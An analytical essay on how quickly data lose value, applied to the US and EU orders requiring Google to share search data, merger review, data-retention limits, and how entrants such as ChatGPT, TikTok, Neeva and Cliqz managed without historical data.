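Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered data sharing mainly because of how Google had gained its scale. A remedy must deny a monopolist the fruits of its violation, and he treated scale as a significant fruit of Google's exclusive deals, which had brought it searches that rivals might otherwise have received. That reasoning supports a limited transfer of data better than an endless supply, because it concerns an advantage Google gained in the past.

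The judge limited Google's index data to one release because he expected rivals to use it to build their own indexes. He thought the crawl times would help them by showing which sites Google visits most often. Tech Policy Press objects that the time of the last crawl shows how recently Google visited a page, not how often.

That is true of any single page but too strong for the list as a whole. Suppose Google visits 1 per cent of pages every day and the rest once a year. A rival that concentrated on the pages Google visited in the past day would then mostly choose well, because about four in five of them are pages Google visits daily. The better objection is that the list goes out of date. It has no pages created after the release, and some of the pages on it will change or disappear.

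For the user data, the interval between releases matters more than the number of releases. The next table shows the average effectiveness of a rival's copy over the six years if each release is complete and current and replaces the one before. Effectiveness is the share of its value that the copy still has.

| Releases | 5% of value lost a year | 21% lost a year | 50% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
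| One, at the start | 86% | 54% | 24% |
| Two, three years apart | 93% | 72% | 42% |
| Every year | 97% | 89% | 72% |
| Every three months | 99% | 97% | 92% |

The middle column uses the rate at which Reddit's discussions of world news lose value. At that rate, two well-spaced releases keep nearly three quarters of the value, so the court's requirement of "at least twice" is more useful than critics suggest. If clicks lose half their value in a year, two releases are a poor substitute for annual ones. Nobody has published a half-life for search clicks, so the court set its minimum without a published estimate.

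Tech Policy Press also cites Google's statement that 15 per cent of the searches it receives each day are new. An earlier data release cannot contain those searches, though it may contain similar ones.

### Access to users in the American order

Google may still pay for default placement, but it may no longer make the payments conditional on exclusivity, and its default agreements can last one year at most. Mehta thought a complete ban on payments might harm phone makers and browser developers that depend on the money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains.

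According to press coverage quoted in the blog post *Google Search Remedies*, he added that allowing the payments "heightened" the need for data sharing. Rivals must still compete with Google's offers to phone makers, so they need a search engine good enough to be worth choosing. Data sharing therefore partly substitutes for taking the defaults away. But Google can bid for the defaults again every year, while the data it has shared get older.

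Qualified competitors can also show Google's search results to their users for five years. In the first year they may do so for up to 40 per cent of their American queries, and the limit then falls. Google is allowed to keep and use very little of what it learns from those queries, so the competitor can keep its users while it collects its own data. The falling limit seems sensible because, in the Chinese experiment with search suggestions, the company learned faster about its own suggestions once it stopped showing the market leader's.

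Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision to allow payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State enforcers argued that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

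Google wants the D.C. Circuit to reverse the monopoly finding itself, MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the order, and Google says enforcers want measures that go beyond it (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

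If data age fast, the dispute over payments matters more to entrants in the long run than the dispute over data. A ban on payments could change how many users each search engine gets every year, but two releases of data can help for only a few years.

### The European order

The Digital Markets Act, a law that regulates the largest online platforms, has required Google to offer search data to rivals in the European Union since March 2024. The trade site PPC Land, which examined the European Commission's reasoning, reports that only one firm took out a licence and that it bought just a small sample.

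Google released the data once a quarter, and they were on average four and a half months old when they arrived. A full quarterly dataset cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. Google also left out every query that fewer than 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed identically over 13 months, which removed 90 to 100 per cent of distinct queries.

The delay was probably a smaller problem than the filter. Even if search data lose half their value in a year, they lose less than a quarter of it in four and a half months. The filter removed almost all the tail queries, which are the ones a small engine most needs help with.

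On 16 July 2026, the Commission replaced this offer with detailed rules. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must share the data with as little delay as it allows itself, as far as technically feasible, but never sooner than seven days after the search. PPC Land adds that the data must come in daily batches. Each recipient can choose how long to receive the data, up to five years, and Google must keep offering it for as long as the law covers its search engine.

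Recipients get the queries, the results Google showed and their positions, and what users clicked on and how long they stayed there, but not Google's algorithms. The price covers the extra cost of sharing, plus a return on the capital this requires, and the return may not exceed Google's average cost of capital. Google can charge a further margin in exceptional cases, for example if the recipient is a very large search engine.

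Before sharing anything, Google must alter the records in several steps:

1. Remove account names, IP addresses and exact times, so that recipients cannot readily attribute separate queries to one person.
2. Drop queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, passwords or street addresses.
3. Make details such as location less precise, or drop queries, until each user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language.

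The second step checks how rare the terms within a query are, whereas Google's old filter checked how rare the whole phrase was. The old filter would have dropped "how to remove candle wax from oak" if only 16 people a year had typed it. The new rules should usually let it through, since each word in it is common.

AI chatbots that search the web can receive the data but may not use them to train general-purpose models. Every recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, so a start-up with no users is ineligible. A recipient must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger than that, have raised more than €50 million. The Commission accepts that the thresholds will exclude some genuine entrants, and suggests that recipients may supply those entrants with better search results.

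Google must begin sharing the data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google promised on its page for applicants to provide a licence agreement from 17 September 2026 and samples of the data from 16 November.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| User data | At least two releases | Daily batches, at least seven days old |
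| Index data | One release | None |
| Duration | Six-year order | Up to five years for each recipient |
| Price | Marginal cost | Extra cost of sharing plus a limited return |
| Exclusive default deals | Banned, with payments still allowed | Outside this order |

A recipient that stays for five years will get about 1,800 batches of data from Google in Europe but is guaranteed only two releases in the United States. Neither order helps with breaking news, because even the European data on an event will arrive the following week at the earliest.

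### The challenges in Europe

In late September 2026, Google challenged the Commission's decision in court. It also asked the court in Luxembourg to suspend the order in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Google warned of "irreversible harm", according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The release of people's searches would be hard to undo even if a court later ended the supply of data.

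In a statement quoted in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026), Google says the order would force it to "share people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". The legal dispute is about when anonymisation has to be complete. Google argues that nobody should be able to identify a user from the data once Google has shared it. The Commission requires Google to alter the data to reduce the risk of identification, and relies on contracts and yearly audits of the recipients to make the remaining risk insignificant.

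DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promotes privacy, complains that recipients of Google's data must pass outside audits, while nobody outside Google audits its reported costs or its figures on what the filters remove. Rijo (2026) reported the complaint in October in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*. Google must submit its cost estimates to the Commission, but the complaint is reasonable because Google's earlier filter made its data nearly worthless to rivals without breaking any explicit rule about what to remove.

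### Objections to sharing, and the replies

Privacy is the most serious objection. Google told a newsletter in April 2026 that its security team had linked queries to named users in less than two hours under the draft European rules. The Commission then revised the rules and had them tested, so the claim may not apply to the final version. PPC Land reports that Google confirmed paying several of the people and groups who responded to the public consultation. The number of objections is therefore a poor guide to their strength, though the payments don't make the arguments wrong.

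The conflict behind the campaign is real, because rare queries are both the most useful to a small engine and the most likely to identify the person who typed them. In May, Google proposed replacing each rare query with the common query closest to it in meaning. The Commission judged its own method more useful to rivals. Google's idea has some merit, since search engines do learn from related phrases, but the replacement could lose the detail that made a rare query hard to answer.

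A three-year-old search about an illness may be nearly useless for ranking today's results, but it is no less private. Sharing old clicks therefore helps rivals little relative to the privacy risk, which is an argument for sharing recent data and requiring recipients to delete them soon. But a continuing supply keeps adding people's searches to what recipients hold, so the safeguards have to work every day for years.

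Another objection is that rivals will copy Google's work instead of improving their own. The data include which results Google showed and in what order, so a recipient could reproduce Google's answers to many queries without understanding how Google chose them. The Commission forbids systematic copying and says the seven-day delay and the five-year limit give recipients a reason to develop their own technology. In the American case, Google (2025) argued that letting recipients resell the data would undermine the purpose of the order, and Mehta largely agreed.

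Sharing might also weaken the incentive to collect data. This seems a minor worry in search, because Google must record clicks to run its own engine and earns advertising revenue from the same searches. The European rules also allow it a further margin if it shows that its own use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting them.

The objection is stronger for firms such as Thomson and CoreLogic, which collect records to sell them. If such a firm had to give rivals every new record at cost, it would have much less reason to collect any. Having to hand over a single copy of past records weakens this incentive less, provided the firm does not expect another such order. Sharing can also weaken the entrant's incentives. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant that expects to receive data spends less on attracting users.

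The last objection is that sharing would achieve little. Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing all of Google's click-and-query data would barely change market shares. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute, in its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), expects sharing to help overcome the barriers of scale.

Part of the disagreement is about which firms would receive the data. Extra data would help Bing little because it is already on the flat part of the learning curve. An engine with 50,000 users has not reached that point, and Cliqz gained a lot on rare queries from extra data. The Commission also argues for including chatbots because, it says, Google's search data make its chatbots better than rival ones at finding web content. The size of that advantage is unknown, and Google's newer ranking model needs far less data than its older ones.

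However, better results do not help a search engine much if nobody tries it. Data sharing is therefore likely to work best alongside measures that bring users to rivals, and those users would also provide new data.

### Merger review

How fast data age also affects how much harm a merger can do. When data age fast, a firm that buys only a database gains a brief advantage. If it buys the whole service and keeps the users, it increases its flow of data for as long as they stay. An authority should therefore ask whether the users come with the data, and worry less about the sale of a failed firm's old click logs than about the purchase of a small but growing competitor.

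Even an old database deserves attention when its data age slowly, because the buyer keeps its advantage and an entrant needs many years to match it. The American authorities therefore had good reason to worry about decades of financial and property records.

The same reasoning applies to the conditions authorities attach to mergers. A copy of slow-ageing records gives a new competitor most of what it needs to start, although RealtyTrac also needed new property records to stay up to date. With fast-ageing data, a copy alone would protect competition for perhaps a year or two, so the authority would also have to require a continuing supply or make the merging firms sell a part of the business that has its own users.

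### Retention limits as a competition tool

A regulator could make every firm delete its data sooner instead of giving entrants more data. This would help an entrant that started late but collects data as fast as the incumbent, because the entrant would have less old data to match.

An entrant with fewer users would probably be worse off under a limit on how long firms keep data, because keeping records for longer is one of the few ways a small firm can make up for having few users. Suppose data lose 5 per cent of their value a year and error is again 1 divided by the square root of the stock. Without a limit, an entrant with a tenth of the incumbent's flow eventually has an error 0.15 higher than the incumbent's. With a one-year limit, the stocks fall to about 10 for the incumbent and 1 for the entrant, and the gap grows to 0.68.

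A limit that applied only to the incumbent would avoid this, but might take a long time to work. In the same example, the entrant would need about 14 years to match the incumbent's single year of data. If data lost half their value each year, the entrant would never catch up, because its stock could not exceed 2.

In search, even a strict limit on how long Google alone could keep data would leave it well ahead of Bing. If Google could keep only three months of data, it would still have as much as Bing collects in nearly four years, and Bing deletes its query data after two years.

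## Firms that entered without a history, and what follows for growth strategy

OpenAI had no long record of what people searched for and clicked on when it added web search to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2024, and no court had yet ordered Google to share anything. Confino (2024), in *ChatGPT releases a search engine, an opening salvo in a brewing war*, described the launch as a break into a market that Google had dominated for decades. Two years later, OpenAI's head of consumer product, Adam Fry, said that ChatGPT handled about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google and had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*.

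Cases like this are weak evidence about the average entrant, because successful entrants are famous and most failures leave no record. These cases are more useful for learning what a particular entrant lacked and how the firm managed without it.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI counts a search whenever ChatGPT uses the web to answer a question. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI has not explained how it compared its figure with Google's. But even half OpenAI's figure would put ChatGPT ahead of Bing, which Schwartz says has 5 per cent of searches.

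In October 2026, Google reported its fastest growth in search queries in five years (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*). ChatGPT therefore seems to have added more Google searches than it took away. *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025) found that no new competitor had entered the market for general search engines, and that people seldom used chatbots to reach a particular website or to shop. OpenAI entered an adjacent market with a product that could do some of what a search engine does.

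On its own, a chatbot can draw only on its training text, so it needs a search engine for anything recent. In April 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Mehta's court how OpenAI had tried to get one. According to *ChatGPT built its own search index* (Rudzki, 2026), OpenAI had begun building its own index of web pages in 2023 and had "significant quality issues" with the search data it bought from suppliers other than Google. It asked to work with Google, which refused.

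OpenAI aimed to answer 80 per cent of queries from its own index. In testimony excerpted in a U.S. Department of Justice trial exhibit, Turley said that it had not reached that goal and that slightly more than half of what users wanted depended on rare queries. He expected the last 20 per cent to be full of them. When Mehta asked how long OpenAI would need to compete with search if it received Google's index and search results, Turley suggested five years, with caveats (Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI*). He was a government witness whose employer stood to gain from data sharing, so he had reason to stress OpenAI's need for the data. But his estimate that OpenAI would need five years even with Google's data suggests that data were only part of what it lacked.

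By mid-2026, OpenAI was combining its own index with other firms' results. For two months, ChatGPT's servers sent out a label giving the source of each search result, and Rudzki found only four values. One was OpenAI's own index, called Labrador, and the other three pointed to outside suppliers. Labrador keeps separate news indexes for the last day, the last week and everything older. The labels are indirect evidence, and Rudzki works for Peec AI, a marketing software company, but *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) also describes an in-house index, which treated sites that license their content to OpenAI no differently from others.

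OpenAI could copy old web pages but not old clicks, and it reached its present size without the clicks. Technology and money explain more of its success than old data do. *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* (Smith, 2026) reports that Fox, a senior Google executive, said he was surprised that ChatGPT was slow and inaccurate and that people took to it anyway. That counts against the premise that the firm with better predictions wins the users, since people accepted worse answers to get a new kind of product. Mehta also found that firms like OpenAI have access to a lot of capital.

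Other firms gained much less from similar technology. Perplexity, which answers questions with a chatbot and web search, had close to 1 billion queries a month when ChatGPT claimed 780 million weekly users, and it was still losing money (Fortune). In December 2024, Google's AI-written summaries handled almost thirty times as many searches as Perplexity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025). The summaries also handled far more searches than ChatGPT, which Turley attributed to distribution (same filing).

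ChatGPT soon became an incumbent itself, which allows a second test. In March 2025, Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and Google's own chatbot, Gemini, about 140 million. If conversations improved a chatbot enough to attract more users, ChatGPT's lead of nearly nine to one should have grown. Instead, its share of the chatbot market had fallen below 50 per cent by June 2026 as Gemini gained share (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*).

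Google had advantages that most entrants lack, though. Gemini draws on Google's search index and ranking, and Google preloads the Gemini assistant on some Android phones. ChatGPT's large flow of data did not protect it from a rival with other data and better distribution, but might still protect it from a start-up.

### TikTok

The Chinese company ByteDance launched Douyin in 2016 and TikTok, its version for other countries, in 2017, when YouTube had already been recommending videos for years. TikTok had a billion monthly users by 2021, even though predicting personal taste is one of the areas where a long history of user data should help most.

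Short videos produce data quickly. An hour of fifteen-second clips involves up to 240 choices to watch or skip, while an hour of ten-minute videos involves about six. TikTok also plays one video at a time, so it can record a reaction to each. It can therefore build a useful history of a new user within days. YouTube's older records came mostly from longer videos that people had picked for themselves, so they were only partly relevant to choosing short videos for users.

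When ByteDance launched TikTok, it had been running a news app built on recommendations since 2012 and could reuse the methods and the engineers. It also gained users through an acquisition. In 2017 it bought Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app popular with American teenagers, for a reported price of up to $1 billion, and it moved those users to TikTok the following year. It reportedly spent nearly as much on advertising in 2018.

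TikTok succeeded through both technology and money, which together gave it a large flow of fresh data in a format where its rivals had little history. ByteDance's own tests, in which new clicks improved predictions, are consistent with this but don't show how much of the growth came from the algorithm. A start-up with the same algorithm but without billions to spend would have learned far more slowly. TikTok's data did not keep others out either, since Instagram and YouTube both built large short-video services afterwards.

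### Neeva and Cliqz

Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business, co-founded Neeva in 2019 to sell search without advertisements. When Neeva closed its search engine in May 2023, the founders wrote in their closing notice that persuading people to pay had been easier than persuading them to try a new search engine.

Neeva's founder did not think a lack of data made entry impossible. He testified that a general search engine needs only 2.5 per cent of users to be competitive, according to Mulholland (2023), in *Key takeaways from the Search trial*. Mulholland is a Google vice-president and chose testimony that suited Google, but the figure is plausible. It is half of Bing's share, and on the learning curve from Bing's logs, an engine with half of Bing's records would have a click-through rate only about two percentage points lower than one with as much data as Google.

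However, 2.5 per cent of all searchers is millions of people, and an entrant has to attract them before it can collect their data, which Neeva never came close to doing. The figure also describes a flow of new data. It implies that an entrant doesn't need years of old records, but the entrant still has to attract enough users to generate that flow.

Google argues that distribution isn't the obstacle either, because people who want Google find it. Mulholland notes that when Firefox made Yahoo its default, the head of Mozilla said users tried "all sorts of different ways to get back to Google". Bing's share of searches on Windows, where it is preloaded, is only "in the teens". Rinehart (2025) reports in *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements* that a European rule requiring Android phones to offer a choice of search engines moved market shares by about one percentage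 point.

Those facts show that placement alone does little, but listing a product on a menu doesn't let people experience it. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of them kept using it. Neeva's founders had described the same problem. The company lacked a cheap way to get people to try its product for long enough to form a habit.

Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich, had a serious shortage of data, which hurt its results for rare queries. Its main owner, the publisher Hubert Burda Media, closed its browser and search engine in spring 2020. Cliqz blamed Google's dominance, a lack of political support and the pandemic.

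The causes are hard to separate because poor results made it harder for Cliqz to win the users whose data would have improved those results. Its owner could have funded it for more years, but that would have helped little without more users. In 2021, Brave, a browser maker with users of its own, bought the search engine that former Cliqz staff had gone on to develop and turned it into Brave Search.

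Bing's weakness against Google should not be blamed on data alone. According to Mulholland, Microsoft's head of search testified that Bing's index had long been far smaller than Google's and that Microsoft had not invested in expanding it until 2019. In 2018, Google's search engineering team was five times as large as Bing's.

### From stock to flow

In their 2020 paper, Valavi and colleagues advise small firms to concentrate on building a stock of data and to rely more on the flow of new data as they grow. The advice fits the statistical theory, in which old data help most where current data are scarce.

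If the old orders of the shop in the earlier examples can never be worth more than 100 current ones, they could make a shop with 20 current orders up to six times as well informed, but would add at most 5 per cent to the information of a shop with 2,000. As a rough guide, a firm can therefore stop paying for historical data once it has several times as many current records as the old ones could ever be worth.

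A young firm has no historical data, so it would have to buy or borrow some. The advice is sound only if somebody will sell suitable records at a low price.

Valavi and colleagues also advise firms to retrain their models more often as their flow grows, because new data then improve the model by more. Cost gives another reason. Suppose that each retraining costs K, and that a model's growing staleness costs the firm c more every month until the next one. If the firm retrains every T months, its average monthly cost is K/T + cT/2, which is lowest when

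T = √(2K/c).

If K is $10,000 and c is $5,000, the firm should retrain every two months. With four times as many users, the same staleness costs it four times as much, so it should retrain every month.

A firm that gives old data less weight instead of deleting them should calculate the weights from its whole dataset, as Valavi and colleagues warn, because a sample makes recent data seem less important than they are. With 200 current orders and 1,000 old ones, the shop should count each current order eleven times as much as an old one. If it calculated the weights from a tenth of its records, with 20 current orders and 100 old ones, it would count each current order only twice as much.

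By the same arithmetic, the right weights depend on a firm's size, which limits what a small firm can learn from a large one. Valavi and colleagues suggest that firms could sell their weights to others in the same market, since the drift is the same for all. But a small shop that copied the ratio of eleven would lose much of the value of its old orders.

### Deciding where and how to enter

An entrant should find out first whether data matter much in its market. In an article for managers, Hagiu and Wright set out seven questions for judging whether customer data give a lasting advantage:

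- How much value do the data add to what the product offers without them?
- How soon do further data stop helping?
- How fast do the data go out of date?
- Can rivals buy or copy the data, or find a substitute?
- Can rivals copy the improvements without having the data?
- Do one customer's data improve the product for that customer or for everyone?
- How quickly can the firm turn what it learns into a better product?

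A smart thermostat fails the second question as a data business because it learns a household's habits within days. An entrant in that market should spend its money on the device. A single answer can outweigh the rest, so the questions don't produce a score. For example, the rarity of the underlying data doesn't matter if rivals can copy an improvement by looking at the product.

A firm that already has some users can test directly how much prediction quality matters to them. It can give a random group slightly worse predictions for a few weeks and record how many leave. If hardly any leave, the leader's data are not keeping customers away from the firm.

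If data do matter, the next task is to measure how fast they age. Rates from other fields are a poor guide, since they differed widely even between forums on one website. The firm can adapt the Reddit method to its own task:

1. Set aside the latest month's records as a test.
2. Train the model on increasing amounts of data from just before that month, to draw a learning curve.
3. Train it on data from one, two and three years earlier, and use the curve to find how much recent data would give the same error.
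4. Add the old data to the recent data, with suitable weights, and measure the improvement.

The last step matters most for entry, because an incumbent uses its old records together with new ones. The old data should come from the same time of year as the test data. Otherwise, a seasonal difference may look like ageing, as it could in the hockey discussions that Valavi and colleagues studied. A firm with no old records can run the test on a public dataset or a purchased sample.

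The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies, treats data as a produced asset if firms use them for more than a year, so statistical agencies have to assume how long data last. In its experimental estimates of 2019, Statistics Canada assumed a life of 25 years for data, 5 for databases and 6 for data science. For comparison, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis depreciates software that firms develop for themselves by about 33 per cent a year.

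These assumptions lead to very different decisions. Data would lose half their value in twelve and a half years if they depreciated evenly over 25 years, but in less than two years if they lost 33 per cent a year. The agencies need a single convention for a whole economy, and they value data mainly by production cost, so a firm cannot use either figure to work out how long its own records will improve its predictions.

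Once the firm knows the rate of loss, it can estimate how much fresh data it needs. Suppose the incumbent has collected data at a steady rate for a long time, and the entrant's product would be good enough with half the incumbent's stock. The table uses the earlier stock equation to show the flow the entrant needs, as a multiple of the incumbent's.

| Value lost each year | To get there in 1 year | In 3 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
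|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When data age quickly, the entrant has a shorter wait, but it still needs at least half of the incumbent's data flow. If its learning curve is flat, a tenth of the incumbent's stock might be enough, and every figure in the table would fall to a fifth of its value. The firm should therefore estimate the required share from its own learning curve and its test on users.

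Few entrants can collect half as much data as the leader across a whole market, but many can in a single segment. Suppose a large shop takes 10 million orders a year, of which 10,000 are for climbing equipment. A new shop that sells only climbing equipment needs just 5,000 orders a year to have half the leader's flow of data in that segment. Specializing works best where records of one product are little help in predicting another, as seems to be the case for Amazon's sales forecasts. It works less well in search, where an engine uses data on many other phrases to improve its results for any one phrase.

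Some cases are rare even within a single market segment. The search engine DuckDuckGo competes on privacy, but its founder testified that it often shows advertisements on rare queries where it shouldn't, because it has too little data to tell which of them come from people who want to buy something. The U.S. Department of Justice says users dislike this.

The best way for an entrant to get data depends on how fast the data age. A single purchase suits records that stay useful, such as property sales. If the data age quickly, a partnership can keep supplying new data. The plaintiffs say Bing's search quality rose after Microsoft began providing Yahoo's results, and one would expect this if Yahoo's users gave Bing more data to learn from. But a potential partner can refuse, as Google did with OpenAI, and an entrant that relies on a partner's data also takes on their weaknesses. A Microsoft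 executive testified that its chatbot, Copilot, was "only as good as the data that Bing has". If Bing gets few questions about local restaurants because its local results are poor, Copilot doesn't learn how to search for them either. From January 2027, search engines in Europe will have Google's query data as another source (Rijo (2026), in *Google drops live prices and trip dates in EU Search*).

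The remaining method is to subsidise use, with low prices, free service or advertising. TikTok did this on a huge scale. An entrant should judge this spending by how long the users stay. If data lose half their value each year, the records of people who leave after a brief promotion are worth an eighth as much three years later, while people who stay keep supplying new records. An entrant that can't afford to keep its users until their revenue covers their cost should choose a smaller segment.

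### Reasons to keep old data

A firm that relies on new data can still have good reason to keep its old data, because some events are too rare to show up reliably in a short record. If a type of fraud or supply failure happens at random, on average once in ten years, a firm with one year of records has about a 10 per cent chance of having seen it. With ten years of records, the chance is about 63 per cent. The old example may be imperfect, but it is worth keeping when the firm has no recent one to replace it.

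A firm needs several years of data to learn seasonal patterns. If a young shop's sales jump in its first December, the cause could be Christmas or the shop's own growth. After three Decembers, it can usually tell the two apart. It doesn't need ten, and the early ones may mislead it if holiday habits change.

Old records also let a firm test a method before relying on it. The firm can train a model on data up to 2023, check its predictions for 2024, and repeat this for other years. A firm that has deleted everything older than a year can't find out whether its model would have stayed accurate through the last recession, or how often its market changes suddenly.

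Better methods may later extract value from old data that present methods miss. In the Netflix contest, old film ratings became more useful once a model allowed for changes in viewers' tastes. A firm that deletes its records of past behaviour cannot collect them again, so keeping them preserves the option of using them later, and storage is usually cheap.

That argument would justify keeping almost everything, because almost any record might prove useful one day. Personal records also remain a privacy risk, however old they are. For most of these purposes, a firm doesn't need every record with a name attached. Monthly totals preserve seasonal patterns, and a small protected sample is often enough for testing. A sample is likely to miss rare events, so the firm has to decide in advance which kinds to keep in full.
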